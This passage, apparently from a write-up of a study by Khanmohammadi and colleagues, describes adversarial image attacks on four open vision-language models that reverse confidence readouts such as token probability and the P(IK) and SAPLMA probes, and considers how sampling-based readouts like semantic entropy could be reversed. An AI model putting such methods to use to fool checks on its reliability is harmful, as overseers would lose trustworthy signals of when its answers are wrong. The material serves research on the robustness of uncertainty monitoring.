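The four models are all open and have at most 12 billion parameters, so the experiments don't establish how the confidence of a much larger model would react. Khanmohammadi and colleagues published their code and a sample of 300 items with the attacked images and scores, which makes the results easier to check and extend.

Most of the answers were also short. To test longer ones, the researchers prompted three of the models to reason and used Molmo's answers, which are longer without prompting. Only about 3% of the attack's steps then left the whole answer unchanged, but the attack still reduced the AUROC of token probability to between 0.08 and 0.35. It pushed the AUROCs of P(IK) and SAPLMA below chance for Gemma and Molmo. For InternVL and LLaVA, both probes' AUROCs stayed between 0.58 and 0.62, not far below their clean values.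 Neither the models' size nor the length of their answers explains this difference.

The main experiments also did not include readouts that compare several sampled answers, such as semantic entropy. The tests with limited KL divergence suggest that these readouts might still work under an attack aimed at a probe, since Gemma's sampled answers hardly changed while its probes reversed. But an attacker who targets the sampled answers has no reason to keep them unchanged. To reverse such a readout, the attack would have to make the samples disagree when the main answer is right and agree when it is wrong, without changing the main answer.
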